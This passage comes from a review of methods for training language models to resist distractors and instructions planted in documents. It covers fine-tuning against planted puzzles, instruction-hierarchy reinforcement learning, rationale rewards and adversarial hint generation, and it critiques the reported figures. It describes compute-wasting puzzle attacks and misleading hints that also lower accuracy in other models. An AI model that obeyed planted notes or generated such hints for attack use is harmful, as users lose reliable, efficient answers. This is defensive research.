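| General knowledge, Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| General knowledge, Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge, distilled Llama-8B | 63.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
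| Judging, Qwen-3-8B | 71.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Judging, Qwen-3-4B | 68.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Judging, Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 60.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| Judging, distilled Llama-8B | 54.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from SFT. Qwen-3-8B gained 53 points on general knowledge with SFT and DPO together, and 51 with SFT alone. DPO alone changed scores by between −4.1 and +1.3 points across all the tests. But DPO used fewer than a third as many training examples as SFT, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training is a poor method in general.

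Training made the distilled Llama model slightly worse at judging, with all three trained versions scoring below the untrained model's already low 5.2%. Phi-4-reasoning-mini recovered most of its general knowledge but remained very poor at judging. Developers can't assume that robustness on one task will carry over to another.

Some of the study's figures do not match. Its conclusion gives the main result as a rise in Qwen-3-8B's "AIME score" from 4.9% to 57.8%, but the table lists that result under general knowledge, with a starting score of 4.5%. The 4.9% is the score after DPO alone. The scores under attack before training also differ from those in the main experiment, where Qwen-3-8B never scored above 2.7% at judging, probably because the training tests used different runs or a different mix of puzzles.

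One result on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, also looks wrong. The distilled Llama model scored 18.5% after SFT and 56.6% after adding DPO, slightly above its original score without an attack. No other model gained more than two points on IFEval from adding DPO. The Llama model's outputs still averaged 13,204 tokens, compared with 2,110 without an attack, which suggests that about a third of them ran to the token limit.

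Trained models can still produce much longer outputs under attack. On general knowledge, Phi-4-reasoning-mini averaged 12,141 tokens under attack after both stages of training, compared with 2,183 before training and without an attack. It had learned to answer correctly, but not to ignore the puzzle without generating many extra tokens, so it would be a good target for an attacker who wants to waste computation. Qwen-3-8B's average rose much less in the same comparison, from 1,790 tokens to 2,181.

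The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. The training and test prompts contained the same five kinds of puzzle, so the gains could depend partly on recognising them. The main results also include only scores under attack. After training, Qwen-3-8B's score on general knowledge was still 26 points below its original score without an attack, and that gap could come from remaining distraction, general ability lost in training, or both.

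### Training a model to treat a document as data

Another approach is to teach a model which instructions have authority. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text from a document or tool ranks below both. Su and colleagues worked on the lowest level of this hierarchy, using documents with three stray notes, as in their DistractionIF benchmark.

They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new examples. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A response earned a fifth of the reward for completing the task, a fifth for keeping the format, and a fifth for each of the three notes it ignored.

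| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Document first, instruction in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 82.1% | 83.0% |

The training examples all had the instruction and document in one message, yet the largest gain came when the instruction was in the system prompt. Scores on the two ordinary tests didn't fall, so this is one of the few defences with direct evidence of no loss on clean tasks. That evidence covers only instruction following, so a test of maths or general knowledge would be needed to rule out other losses.

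The gains may reflect a fairly small change in behaviour. A response must meet five conditions to pass. If it met each one independently with the same probability *p*, the pass rate would be *p*⁵, and *p* would only need to rise from about 0.88 to 0.92 to raise the pass rate from 54% to 66%. The perplexity ratio between bad and correct responses also rose only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.51.

Even after training, the model failed on a quarter to a third of the examples. The notes were accidental, came from the same generation process in training and testing, and did not change in response to the defence. An attacker could write more persuasive instructions. The score also doesn't count reasoning tokens, so a model could pass even after reasoning at length about whether to follow a note.

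### Rewarding a model for finding the useful passage

Lee and colleagues created a training set called NoisyInstruct from questions, answers, helpful hints and distractors. Some examples contain only a question, while others add a hint, a distractor or both. The team then compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two kinds of reinforcement learning.

The simpler kind rewards a correct final answer, but a model can use the wrong passage, or none, and still answer correctly from memory. The other kind adds a rationale-aware reward (RARE). While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked section. A second model compares this section with the correct reference and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

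Suppose a prompt gives a train's departure time in one sentence and the time of an unrelated flight in another. If the reward depends only on the answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful reading. RARE also requires the model to pick out the sentence about the train.

The table gives average scores, again harmonic means, with distractors that resembled the question.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer, plus RARE |
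|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE had the best average for all three models, and it also did best with random documents and unrelated chats. But most of the gain for the two smaller models came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and RARE added about two points to that. For Qwen3-30B, the total gain was under three points.

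Two of the largest reported gains are misleading. The distilled Llama model's harmonic mean quadruples, mainly because one customer-service score rises from 0.8% to 7.2%. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores rises 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report a 55% gain, from 35.7 to 55.5. But the eleven scores they list have a harmonic mean of only 44.7, which makes the gain about 25%.

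SFT reduced the scores of both Qwen models by about a third. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier abilities. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, however, found that SFT gave most of the benefit. The difference may be partly due to the models' scores before SFT. The planted puzzles had pushed several scores close to zero, so a model that learned to reject the puzzles could gain a lot even if it forgot something else. The models in the noise tests had much more accuracy to lose.

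*Lost in the Noise* concludes that RARE also improves performance on clean prompts without trade-offs, but its main training results cover only prompts with distractors. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the trained models, and the same procedure produced the hard distractors for both training and testing. RARE requires a correct reference passage for each example and a judge to check the model's selection, which makes the training data more expensive than questions with answers alone.

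### Training against distractions that keep changing

A fixed training set can't adapt to an attacker who changes tactics. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write plausible but misleading hints for maths problems and to solve the problems despite those hints. Because the model trains in both roles, the hints change as its reasoning improves.

For each problem, the model first makes eight attempts without a hint. It then writes two hints and makes eight attempts with each. If *p*(*q*) is the success rate on question *q* without a hint and *p*(*q*, *h*) the rate with hint *h*, the adversary's reward is

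*p*(*q*) − *p*(*q*, *h*).

A hint that cuts the reasoner's successes from seven in eight attempts to two in eight earns the adversary a reward of 0.625. If the reasoner solves a problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, no hint can earn more than 0.125. The adversary therefore gets most of its reward from problems that the reasoner can solve without a hint but often fails with one. The reasoner earns a reward for correct answers both with and without hints, which is meant to protect its ordinary ability.

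In this case, accuracy on problems without distractors improved. The table gives the average across seven sets of maths problems, after training on the same budget. DAPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Untrained | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

The gains in robustness were smaller. On three tests with generated distractors, Qwen3-4B's average loss of accuracy from distraction fell from 10.5 points to 8.1. The loss fell from 9.4 points to 4.9 on general-knowledge questions, but stayed at about 3 on school maths with irrelevant details. The robustness comparison leaves out the model trained with DAPO, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the misleading hints and how much from additional training in reasoning.

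Seirênes requires 26 outputs per problem, counting the hints, compared with eight for ordinary training. To check whether the extra attempts explained the improvement, the researchers ran Seirênes and two versions of DAPO, with 8 and 24 attempts per problem, for 40 hours each on identical hardware. Seirênes reached the highest accuracy of the three on AIME 2025. Four hints per problem worked better than two, but full training with four would have exceeded the researchers' computing resources.

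Training on hints that changed during training also worked better than training on a fixed set, even one written by Gemini 3 Flash. Of these defences, this one comes closest to facing an adaptive attacker, but the adversary adapts only during training. The robustness tests used existing benchmarks and did not search for new hints that fool the finished model. The hints were mostly half-true steps towards a solution, so training on them may not help against a separate Markov decision process used as a decoy. The method can also help attackers, since hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about four to five points.

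Seirênes and the other training methods reward correct or undistracted answers, but none directly penalises tokens spent on a distraction. Wang and colleagues propose rewarding concise reasoning and training models on problems with missing or contradictory premises, so that they learn to ask for clarification or decline to answer. *ReasoningBomb* proposes training models on the long-reasoning puzzles that its own attack generates. Neither proposal has test results. A developer who tried them would need to test the model on hard legitimate problems as well as attacks, because a model that learns to stop early could also give up on questions that need long reasoning.
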